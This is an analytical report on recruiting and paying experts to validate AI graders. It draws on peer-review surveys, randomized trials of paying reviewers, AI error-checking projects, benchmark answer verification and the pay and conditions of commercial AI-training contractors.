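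In the citation survey, AI researchers reported putting more effort into checking citations than human-computer interaction researchers did. Yet 13% of the AAAI respondents failed the attention checks, compared with 6% of the CHI respondents. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be due to chance, and Fang and colleagues removed the people who failed before comparing the fields. Still, it would be risky to choose experts by how careful they say they are.

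### Credit, distrust and confidentiality

Michael Bruno, a radiology professor, argues in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review, or Will it Only Make Things Worse?* that researchers have essentially no incentive to review papers. IOP Publishing's 2024 survey asked researchers to score possible forms of recognition. They most wanted to hear the journal's final decision on the paper, and they also valued feedback on their review. Having their name on the published article came last, so they did not seem eager for public credit. Among those who described bad experiences, by far the most common complaint was that editors had ignored their reports.

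That suggests an easy improvement. People validating an AI grader could tell the experts what changed because of their checks. For example, a chemist has some reason to do more checks if she learns that her first ten led the department to stop using the grader for spectroscopy.

Cash and in-kind benefits ranked last among the reasons for accepting an invitation, although they had become more important since 2020. People may understate the appeal of money because interest in the paper is a more flattering reason to give. Experiments that offer reviewers a fee are a better test of how much money matters to them.

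Distrust of AI is harder to connect to refusals. IOP Publishing's 2025 survey covered AI's role in peer review, but not why people decline to review. Of those who answered, 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on peer review, 37% expected a negative one and 22% were neutral. One respondent refused to submit papers to, or review for, any journal that allows any use of AI language models in its peer review. So distrust can lead to refusal, but one comment among 348 respondents can't show how often it does. Distrust could also lead people to take part, because sceptics may be the most eager to catch an AI grader's mistakes.

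Respondents also worried about confidentiality, especially about unpublished papers ending up on outside AI platforms. Others asked who is responsible when a journal wrongly accepts or rejects a paper because of an AI review. An expert who checks an AI grader could raise both objections. The department can answer the first by explaining where the AI grader stores the work and who can read it. Promising to protect the data won't settle the second, which is about liability.

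The rise in strong opinions about AI may partly reflect who replied. Between 2024 and 2025, the neutral share in the two IOP surveys fell from 36% to 22%. The same fall would have occurred if nobody had changed their mind but neutral people had become half as likely as everyone else to reply. This can't account for the whole change, because the positive share would then have risen from 29% to about 35%, and it actually rose to 41%. IOP Publishing warns that the 2025 sample was much smaller and came from a different population.

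### Who is missing from the answers

The people who decline a checking task are often the same people who skip the survey about it. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers get too many review requests. If 1% of them answer a survey and 5% of the others do, the organiser receives 5 replies from the first group and 25 from the second. The response rate is 3%, and 17% of respondents say they get too many requests, although the real share is 50%. IOP Publishing's 2024 survey had about the same response rate, and its published share was close to 17%.

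Many experts who don't take part give no reason. Bruno writes that journal editors often never hear back from the reviewers they invite, and that those who do reply mostly decline. An organiser can't tell whether a specialist who didn't reply was too busy, objected to AI or never saw the email. But the organiser knows the field and career stage of everyone on the list, and can check whether those who didn't reply differ from those who did. Briefly following up with a few non-responders, chosen at random, would reveal more about their reasons than another mass mailing.

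People who answer surveys may not want to admit everything. In the 2025 survey by IOP Publishing, 32% of respondents said they had used AI to help with peer review, mostly to polish a review they had already written. Only six of the 348 said they had uploaded a full paper and asked an AI to write the report. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis of reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, by Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The analysis classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated, although the conference's rules forbade this. Computer scientists may use AI more than physicists do, and detection software makes mistakes, but some of the gap could come from reviewers not admitting how they used AI.

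Other surveys give different figures. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025, and its announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), reports that 53% of reviewers use AI. It does not give the number of researchers invited. *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary by the standards organisation NISO, overstates this result as over half of all researchers globally. It also reports that use ranges from 77% in China to 31% in North America, so the overall figure depends heavily on where the respondents live. Even at the lowest of these rates, an organiser should expect some of its own experts to use AI.

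All of these surveys are about researchers, who can usually turn down a review without giving a reason. A teacher or examiner whose employer tells her to moderate AI marks may not have that choice. If she is short of time or dislikes the system, she may approve the marks without reading the answers, and her employer will still record every check as complete.

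## Experiments with paying expert reviewers

Researchers in IOP Publishing's 2024 survey ranked cash and in-kind benefits last among their reasons for accepting an invitation to review. Three journals have nevertheless tested offering reviewers money. An economics journal and a medical journal compared reviewers who received an offer with reviewers who didn't, while a biology journal started paying reviewers at the same time as it overhauled how it recruits them.

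All three trials studied ordinary peer review, the closest task with controlled evidence on payment. Checking an AI grader differs in two ways that affect what a fee buys. An editor can often tell from a peer reviewer's report whether she read the paper, but a specialist can confirm an AI grader's marks without reading the work it graded. Academics also review papers partly because they need other people to review theirs. They have less reason to feel they owe the owner of an AI grader a favour, so a fee might matter more to them for that work, but none of these trials tested this.

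### Deadlines, cash and publicity at an economics journal

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The control group had six weeks to submit a report, and a second group had four. A third group also had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publicly post how long each referee took.

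The shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, although referees faced no penalty for missing it. The $100 payment cut another eight days, mostly because referees who were close to the deadline hurried to meet it. Publicity had a smaller effect overall, but it worked well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of the three measures made much difference to how many referees agreed to review or to the quality of their reports.

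Shortening the deadline cost nothing and saved more time than the $100 payment did, so a chemistry department that wants its AI grader checked quickly should probably try that before paying for speed. But the trial gives little reason to expect that either measure will persuade more specialists to agree to review.

### $250 a review at *Critical Care Medicine*

The medical trial offered money for finishing a review. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, describe how the journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated between two kinds of invitation from September 2023 to March 2024. For two weeks every invitation to review a research article included an offer of $250, for the next two weeks none did, and so on. Reviewers received the cheque only if they delivered the review. The journal sent 715 invitations in all:

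| | No offer | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 144 (48%) | 218 (53%) |
| Completed | 127 (42%) | 206 (50%) |
| Completed, as a share of those who accepted | 88% | 94% |
| Median time to a completed review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score (out of 100) | 75 | 75 |

The difference in acceptance has a P value of .20, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the offer had no effect. The difference in completion is harder to attribute to chance. The odds of getting a review were 206 to 208 with the offer and 127 to 174 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.84, where 1 would mean no effect).

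The trial supports a modest rise in completed reviews, but several accounts present acceptance as its result. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* gives the 53% and 48% acceptance figures without the P value, and Academica's *Compensating peer reviewers may speed up publishing process* reports that payment increased the number of accepted invitations. In an interview with Chagas (2025) in *Peer review in the spotlight*, David Maslove, who ran the trial with Christopher Cotton, quotes the completion figures but describes them as the share of people who accepted.

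The offer may still have persuaded some people to accept. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points in acceptance to a rise of about 12. If the observed rates are taken at face value, a little over half of the extra reviews came from more people accepting, and the rest came from fewer people dropping out afterwards. Among reviewers who accepted, 12% of those who were unpaid never delivered a review, compared with 6% of those offered money.

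Even the completion result is fragile. The published confidence interval almost exactly matches one calculated as if all 715 invitations were independent. But the invitations covered only 131 papers and went out in about a dozen two-week blocks, so they were not quite independent. If a dull paper puts off everyone invited to review it, or if one block fell in a busy season, the true uncertainty is larger, and the interval already starts at 1.01. The trial's supplement, *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), reports that the planned sample could reliably detect a rise of about 9 to 11 points, but the observed rise was 7.6 points.

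The handling editors scored quality on a scale where most decent reviews should fall between 71 and 80. A score of 50 or less meant that the reviewer seemed not to have read the paper or had been abusive. Editors scored only 205 of the 333 reports, so a difference among the other 128 would not have shown up. The middle half of the scores ran from 66 to 90 in the paid group and from 70 to 85 in the unpaid group. The wider spread in the paid group may be chance, or the fee may have brought in some worse reviews and some better ones without changing the median.

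### What an additional review costs

*Critical Care Medicine* received 49.8 reviews per 100 invitations that offered $250, compared with 42.2 per 100 that offered no payment. The fees came to about $12,440 per 100 paid invitations, so each of the roughly 7.6 additional reviews cost about $1,640. That is more than six times the $250 fee because about 42 of the 50 paid reviewers would have done the review without payment.

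The $1,640 figure is very uncertain. If the true rise in completion were about 15 points, the top of its 95% range, each additional review would cost around $830. At the bottom of the range, where the rise is almost zero, each would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

*Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a Peer Review Congress abstract by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, estimates that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. That would cover about 600 reviews, only about 90 of them additional. Cotton told Chagas that the effects were probably too small to justify the expense at most journals, though payment might be worthwhile in a pandemic or another crisis.

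A journal can get the same number of reviews for less money by inviting more people. At the unpaid completion rate, it would need 118 invitations to get the 50 reviews that 100 paid invitations produced. The editor's time for sending the extra 18 would cost far less than $12,440. This only works if there are 18 more qualified people to ask. A department whose exam answers concern one branch of spectroscopy may already have asked everyone qualified to review them.

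The cost also depends heavily on how many people would have done the work for free:

cost per additional review = fee × paid completion rate / (paid completion rate − unpaid completion rate)

Suppose that only 5% of specialists would check an AI grader's marks without pay, and that a $250 fee raises this to 15%. The department then pays $375 ($250 × 15/10) for each additional batch, even though the fee raises completion by only 10 points. A fee wastes less money when few people would have volunteered, and the very low response rates to surveys about AI and peer review suggest that few specialists may volunteer to check an AI grader. The department could test this cheaply by offering the fee to a random half of its specialists and comparing the two halves' completion rates.

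### Contracts and £220 a paper at *Biology Open*

*Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports on a pilot in which *Biology Open*, a journal published by The Company of Biologists, contracted reviewers before it had papers for them. The pilot ran from July to December 2024 and covered the manuscripts of two of the journal's ten academic editors. The journal signed up 80 reviewers on two kinds of contract. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* describes the terms. Freelancers received £220 per manuscript and had one business day to accept or decline an invitation. Reviewers on a retainer received £600 a quarter and had to take every manuscript they were sent, up to three. Both groups had four working days to submit a review.

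The handling editor then scored each review 0, 50 or 100. A reviewer who scored 0 received no fee and no further invitations under the scheme, and one who scored 50 received advice on how to improve. Payment therefore depended on quality as well as delivery, an incentive that a flat fee lacks in theory.

All 20 manuscripts in the pilot received a first decision within seven business days, with an average of 4.6. Gorelick (2025), in *Biology Open 2024*, notes that the pilot covered only 7% of the year's submissions. Every review received the top score of 100. The reviews may all have been good, but the scale did not separate the better ones from the worse.

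The pilot was expensive for its size. EASE puts the total cost at £50,000 to £60,000, including staff time, new software and £5,815 in legal fees for the contracts. Payments to reviewers came to £16,820, or about £840 per manuscript. Two freelance reviews would have cost £440, so a large part of these payments probably went on retainers for reviewers who had too little to do. Gorelick and Clark found the freelance contract better value, and the journal kept it.

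*Biology Open* made the scheme its default in the spring of 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* compares the manuscripts that went through it that year with those that still went through conventional review:

| | Conventional review | Paid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| Invitations with no reply | 39% | 13% |
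| Reviews completed by those who accepted | 87% | 98% |
| Average time to first decision | 37.7 working days | 5.5 working days |
| Papers finally accepted | 61% | 59% |

Overall, 20% of conventional invitations and 66% of paid ones led to a review (acceptance rate multiplied by completion rate). An editor therefore needed about five conventional invitations per review, or one and a half paid ones. If the fee had caused the whole difference, each additional review would have cost about £320 in fees, far less than at *Critical Care Medicine*.

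But the journal did not assign manuscripts to the two systems at random. In the pilot, the paid group consisted of manuscripts that went to two particular editors. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that in 2025 the journal used conventional review for manuscripts that none of its contracted reviewers had the expertise to assess, and for those transferred from sister journals that had already rejected them. Finding reviewers for a paper on an unusual topic takes longer under any system, so the comparison overstates the paid scheme's advantage.

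The journal's overall figures avoid this problem because they include every manuscript that went to review. The median time from submission to a first decision with reviews was 33 days in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. Dividing easy and hard papers between groups can't produce a drop like that across the whole journal. The mean fell by a smaller proportion, from 46 days to 17, presumably because a minority of papers still took a long time. The journal did become much faster, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from paying reviewers.

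### Why *Biology Open* gained weeks and *Critical Care Medicine* gained a day

The £220 fee, $284 by Slashdot's conversion, was only slightly more than the $250 paid at *Critical Care Medicine*, so the size of the payment explains very little.

The results differ partly because the journals measured different things. The 11 and 12 days at *Critical Care Medicine* are the time reviewers took to return a review after being invited. *Biology Open* counted from submission to decision, which includes the search for reviewers. If each review takes five invitations, an editor who wants two reviews has to send about ten. At two invitations a week, the search alone takes five weeks. *Biology Open* cut most of that time by keeping a list of reviewers who had already agreed to the terms and had to answer within a day. *Critical Care Medicine* added an offer of payment to its usual letter but didn't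 change how it searched for reviewers.

The deadline matters as well. *Biology Open*'s reviewers had four working days and lost the fee if they were late. At the *Journal of Public Economics*, a shorter deadline sped up referees even without payment, so some of *Biology Open*'s reviewers would probably have been faster with the deadline alone.

*Biology Open* also drew on people who had chosen to do this kind of work. In a recruitment notice, *Fast & Fair peer review*, the journal asks scientists to apply to join the pool and states the fee and the time limit. Anyone too busy to return a review in four days could choose not to apply. The 67% acceptance rate leaves those people out, whereas the 53% at *Critical Care Medicine* includes everyone the journal approached. If half the scientists *Biology Open* approached had turned down the contract, its acceptance rate counted from the first approach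 would be about 33%. Outside reviewers who assessed *Fast & Fair peer review* on the platform PREreview asked how many people the journal had contacted and why any had refused.

The editors seem to have sped up too. In Gorelick's figures, the median time to reject a paper without sending it to reviewers fell from 7 days in 2023 to 3 in 2024 and 2 in 2025.

A journal would have to contract two pools of reviewers on the same deadlines and pay only one to isolate the effect of the fee. Until someone does, the practical lesson from *Biology Open* is to make arrangements with reviewers in advance. A department that marks exams every term could agree the topics, dates and fee with its specialists before the first answers arrive. The advantage is smaller for a one-off check, because recruiting the pool takes as long as finding the checkers.

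### Does payment drive out duty?

One long-standing objection to paying reviewers is that money may replace the motives they already have, an effect economists call crowding out. A professor who reviews for free is doing her colleagues a favour. If the journal offers her $250 for a day's work, she may start to think of it as a badly paid job and say no. Academica reports that some academics also worry that fees will lead reviewers to put quantity before quality.

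These trials found no sign that fees reduced participation. Acceptance barely changed at the economics journal, and at *Critical Care Medicine* it was 5 percentage points higher with the offer. But these are net figures. A 5-point rise could mean that the offer persuaded 10 people in every 100 and deterred 5, and if those 5 were the most conscientious reviewers, the journal would be worse off despite the higher acceptance rate.

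A better test is how the same referees behave after the payments stop. If the $100 had replaced their sense of duty, they should have become slower than referees who had never been paid. Chetty and colleagues found that they were no slower than the group that had only had the four-week deadline, and found no effect on how quickly they worked for other journals. This is good evidence against lasting damage from a small reward for punctuality, but it doesn't rule out damage from larger fees paid for years.

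It is less clear whether fees attract weaker reviewers. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* saw no difference in quality, though their scoring had the gaps already described. At *Biology Open*, according to Research Information, the paid scheme produced fewer low-scoring reports than conventional review. The journal could refuse to pay for a poor report and drop the reviewer, so the improvement may be real. But the PREreview assessors point out that the editors in the pilot apparently knew which reviews were paid and might have scored them more kindly. Editors may also hesitate to give a colleague a 0 if the colleague then loses the £220 fee.

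All of these scores measure how good a report looked to an editor. Nobody planted errors in the papers to see whether paid reviewers caught more or fewer of them. That gap matters more now than when the economists ran their experiment, because a reviewer in a hurry can ask a chatbot for a respectable report. A fee that depends on delivering within four days and sounding helpful rewards reviewers who do this. NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI* reports that 87% of early-career researchers in the Frontiers survey said they used AI to evaluate manuscripts.

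Payment could also become less effective as more journals offer it. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) accepts that a fee probably creates a sense of commitment but doubts that paying reviewers can work at scale. When few journals pay, a fee can lead a reviewer to prioritise one paper over others. If every journal paid the same, that advantage would disappear, although reviewers might spend more time on reviewing overall. Some organisations other than journals also pay reviewers, including The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research.

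The case for unpaid work is weakest for people without an academic salary. Schroter, Harmston and colleagues explain in *Exploring Views on Remuneration for Review* that the medical publisher BMJ announced in November 2024 that it would pay its patient and public reviewers from 2025. A retired examiner or self-employed translator asked to check an AI grader is in much the same position as those patients. No employer is paying for her time, and she has no papers of her own awaiting review, so she has little sense of academic duty for a fee to weaken.

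## Volunteer and paid schemes in operation

Several organisations already get experts to check AI output, research papers or test questions, for rewards ranging from nothing to $1,000 an hour. Their records show what is feasible and at what price, but not how much of the work experts would have done without the reward, because the schemes didn't compare rewarded experts with similar unrewarded ones.

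### The Black Spatula Project

In 2024 a study containing a simple calculation error reported worrying amounts of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen tools, and many people threw theirs away. Steve Newman started the Black Spatula Project to test whether AI could catch such errors, and more than 240 people joined its online discussions within days.

The project had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025, according to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The AI analysis cost between 15 cents and several dollars per paper, and the false alarm rate was around 10%. Newman told *Nature* that the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to confirm the errors.

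The Black Spatula Project recruits experts through a spreadsheet where they enter their name and field, and its website mentions no fee. Anyone can run a paper through a chatbot, but confirming the result often takes specialist knowledge. One of the first errors members reported to an author was in how a study grouped mild and severe cases of dengue fever.

The experts' workload depends on what the 10% means. Suppose 50 of the 500 papers contain a serious error and the AI finds 30 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 450 sound papers, the experts have 75 papers to check, and 45 of those (60%) are false alarms. If 10% is instead the share of flags that are wrong, they have only about 33 papers to check, and about 3 of those are false alarms. Volunteers will probably tolerate the second ratio for much longer.

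Newman says in FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* that the project soon became far more complicated than he had imagined. Its members also collect papers with proven errors, so that they can test an AI without asking experts for a new opinion. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* takes the same approach with a test set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The researchers confirmed the errors with the papers' authors and with human annotators.

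A set like this shows how many known errors an AI misses, which is hard to learn by checking only what it flags. It is less useful for counting false alarms. If the AI flags something that isn't on the list, that may be a real error that others overlooked, and only an expert can tell whether it is.

### YesNoError and its unchecked flags

YesNoError works on a much larger scale. According to heise online, it had scanned more than 37,000 papers within two months of its launch and listed those with apparent errors on its website before humans had checked most of them.

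A later count on yesnoerror's site, *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, lists 40,318 papers scanned and 1,333 flagged. The AI raised a writing issue in 1,256 of the flagged papers (94%) and a mathematical one in 180 (14%). Many of the writing issues are trivial, such as a misspelt drug name or a switch between past and present tense. Other flags are matters of judgement, such as a complaint that an experiment on mice lacked a control group. The number of flagged papers is therefore a poor guide to how many papers contain a serious mistake.

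At the site's average cost of $0.30 per paper, the scanning cost about $12,000. If an expert needed an hour per flagged paper and charged $100, checking all of them would cost about $133,000, or 11 times as much. Checking only the 180 papers with mathematical flags would cost $18,000. The project could also pay experts $10,000 to check 100 flagged papers picked at random, and so estimate the share of false alarms to within about 10 percentage points. Publishing that error rate beside the list would be fairer to the listed authors.

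YesNoError planned to pay people to check its results through ResearchHub, an online platform that rewards reviewers with its own cryptocurrency. In August 2025, the blog article *yesnoerror enters public beta to audit* (2025) described a marketplace for rewarding verification as still under development. YesNoError also has its own cryptocurrency token, YNE, which lets holders request priority reviews of papers, according to CoinDesk.

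Paying checkers in the YNE token would create a conflict of interest. If the token's price rises with the tool's reputation, a checker who holds it has a reason to confirm the AI's flags. Paying in cash, or in a currency whose value doesn't depend on the tool's success, would avoid this.

ResearchHub already runs a paid review system that could be used for expert checks of AI-generated assessments. Its *Peer Review Guidelines* let anyone write a review for a posted bounty without asking permission, and editors judge the quality before they release the payment. Each person can submit only one review every four days, which limits how much anyone can earn by rushing. Open participation makes recruiting easy, but the editors have to vet the reviews, and they need enough expertise to tell a good check from one that merely sounds good.

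AI error-finding has improved since YesNoError's first scans, which used OpenAI's o1 model. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI is finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker looked for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers and could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. A proposed fix may save experts time, since checking a corrected equation is usually quicker than working out what a vague criticism means.

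### Bounties for errors

ERROR, a programme founded by Malte Elson and colleagues, pays people to look for mistakes in published papers. It copies the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Reviewers get a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are, and the programme also pays authors who agree to take part (The Publication Plan, *Uncovering scientific errors*, 2024). The rewards have ranged from 250 to 2,500 Swiss francs.

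Unlike a flat fee, a bonus for finding errors gives a reviewer a reason to read the paper. But the incentive weakens if errors are rare. Suppose a thorough check takes ten hours and the reviewer values her time at 100 francs an hour. A bonus of 2,500 francs justifies the effort only if she has at least a 40% chance of finding an error serious enough to earn it. The bonus also gives her a reason to exaggerate small mistakes, so someone independent has to decide how serious each one is.

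The programme started slowly. In 2024 it had completed one review and had 12 under way, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, an interview with the neuroscientists Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel. The programme reviewed Wessel's paper after Elson, who had been at college with him, wrote and asked him to take part. The review found errors, and Wessel contacted the journal, but the editor decided they did not warrant a correction.

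Requiring the author's consent helps the reviewer get data and code, but authors who suspect that their work contains a serious error may well refuse. The papers in the programme would then look more reliable than the literature as a whole. ERROR was still offering paid reviews in 2026, judging by the abstract of an April talk by Elson in the *Global metascience seminar monitor* (2026).

### The Unjournal

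The Unjournal pays researchers to evaluate papers but does not publish the papers. According to its *For prospective evaluators*, first-time evaluators without a public reviewing record start at $200, while returning evaluators and people with a strong record get $300 to $400. These totals include a $100 bonus for promptness. Seniority and academic titles don't count towards the higher rate.

A first-time evaluator who submits late stands to lose half her fee, so the bonus should push her to finish on time. The higher rate for returning evaluators may also encourage careful work. If The Unjournal won't ask her again after a careless first evaluation, she loses $300 or more for each later evaluation it would have offered her. That would not motivate a professor who never planned to return.

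The Unjournal's fees have fallen. In February 2024 the minimum for a prompt and complete evaluation was $400, according to an earlier version of its *How to get involved*. In a later version, The Unjournal gives a target average of $350, including prizes, and hopes to return to $450 or more with future funding.

The Unjournal turns first to people who have already signed up as evaluators. This should raise its acceptance rate, as *Biology Open*'s pool did. According to the Unjournal's *Evaluation ('refereeing')*, the organisation also looks for complementary expertise, checks for conflicts of interest and favours people who have written careful evaluations before, but leaves room for early-career researchers.

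Signing up is a much weaker commitment than reviewing, so the size of a reviewer pool is a poor guide to how many people would deliver a review if asked. One publishing platform pays $100 per review and has more than 500 registered reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?*. It has published 50 papers and rejects about 60% of submissions, so it has probably decided on about 125. Even if each of those got two reviews, that is only about 250 reviews, or one for every two people registered.

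The Unjournal publishes every evaluation with a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets others cite it. Evaluators can sign their evaluations or stay anonymous. An early-career researcher who criticises a famous economist may prefer anonymity, while another may want the evaluation on her CV. Researchers in IOP Publishing's survey showed little interest in being named on the published article, but a citable evaluation is a separate publication. Offering the choice requires almost nothing from The Unjournal.

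The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* argues that payment also changes why people review. Editors of less prestigious journals often have to rely on personal contacts, including people they have some power over, and some reviewers use their reports to win citations or attack rivals. Paid evaluators want more work, so they have more reason to write what the organiser values. But this improves the evaluations only if the organiser can recognise a good one. Publishing the evaluations helps, because readers can comment on poor ones.

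The Unjournal has also considered using its evaluations to test AI reviewers, and has since compared them with reviews by GPT-5 Pro. *Proposal for comparing LLM-generated reviews to Unjournal evaluations*, a set of working notes from 2025, lists the high quality of the human reviews as an advantage and attributes it to the reviewers being paid. But payment doesn't necessarily make reviews better. At *Critical Care Medicine*, the median quality score was 75 with and without a $250 offer. The Unjournal's careful selection of evaluators is a better reason to trust its evaluations.

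Contributors to the notes also disagreed about what to compare the AI with. One warned against treating human evaluations as the gold standard and proposed that other experts rate human and AI reviews without knowing which was which. Another replied that an AI able to predict the experts' criticisms and ratings might already be good enough to use widely, and wondered why anyone should trust the experts rating the reviews more than the experts who wrote them.

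### Paying for questions with reliable answers

Many AI graders compare an answer with a reference answer that an expert wrote. If the reference answer is wrong, the grader will mark correct answers as wrong, however well it compares the two. To prevent this, two well-known sets of test questions used quite different schemes for paying experts.

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. One expert wrote each question, a second answered it and suggested changes, and a third answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with unrestricted use of the web. The writer earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the people from other fields failed. The experts also earned a bonus for answering correctly.

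The bonuses discourage the obvious ways to cheat. If a writer made a question hard by making it vague, the experts would also get it wrong, and the writer would lose money. A wrong reference answer would also cost the writer money, because competent experts would choose a different option. Experts choose their own answer before they see the writer's, so they can't just approve it. But the scheme treats the writer's answer as correct when it calculates the experts' bonuses, so an expert who is right when the writer is wrong earns less.

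Experts answered 65% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 34% for the outsiders. The experts' figure rises to 74% when leaving out the misses they recognised as their own clear mistakes after seeing the writer's answer and explanation. The remaining disagreements could come from bad questions or from mistakes the experts still didn't see.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, offered question writers a share of $500,000 in prizes. Writers could submit a question for human review only if leading AI models failed it, and experts then reviewed the questions in two rounds. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

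Keeping only the questions that an AI fails raises the share with wrong reference answers, because the AI is marked wrong when it answers those questions correctly. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the AI correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. If the AI correctly answers 95% of the sound questions, about half of the surviving questions are faulty, so experts have to check the survivors more carefully as AI improves.

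Five minutes is very little time for an expert to check a question. Paying experts $100 to spend an hour on each of the 2,500 final questions would have cost $250,000, or half the prize money. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. That figure may not hold for the exam's other subjects, such as mathematics.

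Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*. They report that AI models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or reference answer had been wrong. If a fifth of the questions on a test had such errors and a model gained 35 points on those questions, its overall score would rise by 7 points without any change in the model.

The models' confidence was also strongly associated with errors in the questions or reference answers. This suggests that experts could start with the questions on which a model confidently disagrees with the reference answer, which are easy to find. Experts should still check a random sample of the rest, because a model that makes the same mistake as the question's writer will agree with the wrong answer. Using AI to decide which reference answers to change also risks circularity, because AI models will then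 tend to score better on the new version even where the change was a mistake.

### The commercial market

The largest market for expert checking supplies AI companies with training data. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI hire contractors to write questions, grade AI answers and correct them. World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺*, a Chinese-language article that draws on reports by the *New York Times*, CBS News and others, gives these rates:

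| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Mercor, generalists who look for errors in AI search results | $50 |
| Mercor, average across its listings | about $105 |
| Alignerr, contractors with qualifications such as a chemistry doctorate | up to $200 |
| Mercor, psychiatric specialists | up to $350 |
| Surge AI, management consultants and investment bankers | $300 to $500 |
| Surge AI, venture capital partners | up to $1,000 |

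The 16 hours needed to check 100 chemistry answers would cost about $1,700 at Mercor's average rate and $3,200 at Alignerr's top rate. The Unjournal pays less, since its target of $350 per evaluation comes to about $44 an hour if the work takes eight hours. A scheme that offers interesting papers and a public evaluation can probably recruit some researchers for less than a company that needs AI answers graded quickly.

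Few contractors can be working full-time at the advertised rates. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors at least $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $105 an hour, that averages about an hour and a quarter of work a day. Some may work long days while others wait for a project.

Contractors can also earn much less per hour than the advertised rate. Amanda Brown, an assistant professor of biology at Tarleton State University in Texas, described piece-rate projects that took far longer than expected and managers who judged her work inadequate without giving a reason. On some projects, contractors get paid only after a supervisor approves the result. Suppose a task pays $180 and should take three hours, or $60 an hour. If it takes six hours, the rate falls to $30. If the supervisor also rejects one task in five, the average falls to $24.

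This arrangement penalises an expert who spends an extra hour on a difficult case. Rejecting work without an explanation makes the problem worse, because a contractor who doesn't know why she failed can't improve and may start guessing what the supervisor wants to see. If the supervisor knows less chemistry than she does, she risks losing pay for an unusual but correct judgement. An organiser who wants honest disagreement should at least give reasons for a rejection and let the expert contest it.

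Deadlines can also be severe, and tired experts are likely to miss more errors. Sommer Wall, a lawyer who worked for Mercor, told the *New York Times* that during one three-day rush she could rest only for short periods on her sofa.

Contractors have sued Handshake, Scale AI and Surge AI, alleging that the companies misclassified and underpaid them. Mercor faces at least seven lawsuits from contractors who allege that a data leak in spring 2026 exposed their personal information, and most of those cases are still pending. A university that hires checkers through such a firm should ask how the firm pays them and protects their data, as well as what it charges.

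Economic conditions help to explain who applies. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 American workers in late 2025, 19% of those with a college degree thought it was a good time to find a good job, compared with 35% of those without one. People who are out of work or underpaid have more reason to accept uncertain contracts. They may be excellent checkers, but a company that wants practising surgeons or senior lawyers has to compete with their current earnings. Brown considers $60 an hour attractive, while Surge AI offers venture capital partners many times that.

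The work can also run out. Carolina Perez Sands, a language consultant who worked with Mercor, said the model learnt so quickly from corrections that within weeks it hardly needed her. Her account fits the worry that experts are training their replacements, although demand for her work may also have fallen for other reasons. Jonathan Stull, Handshake's chief operating officer, expects giving feedback to AI to become a routine part of all white-collar work. But the economist Anton Korinek, who works at Anthropic, thinks demand for such guidance should shrink as AI improves. If he is right, experts have less reason to protect their reputation with a data company, because they may have no future work to lose.

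### When the right experts aren't available

Payment doesn't help much if an organiser can't find people with the right expertise. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI tool that helps people revise essays and design rubrics, the tables of criteria that graders use. They had an AI grader score the results because they thought human ratings would cost too much, and then wanted experts to check its scores. Rubric experts were hard to recruit, so the team limited this check to essays and hired two English tutors from a university tutoring centre.

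Each tutor received $70.50 for grading 60 essays within a day, or about $1.18 per essay. If each essay took five minutes, the pay was around $14 an hour. Both tutors graded the same 24 essays, and each graded another 36 alone, so together they covered 96 of the 192 essays. They worked independently and did not know what kind of AI feedback the writers had received.

The tutors agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96 for total scores and between 0.80 and 0.87 for the four criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two tutors from the same centre may share marking habits, so tutors from different universities might agree less.

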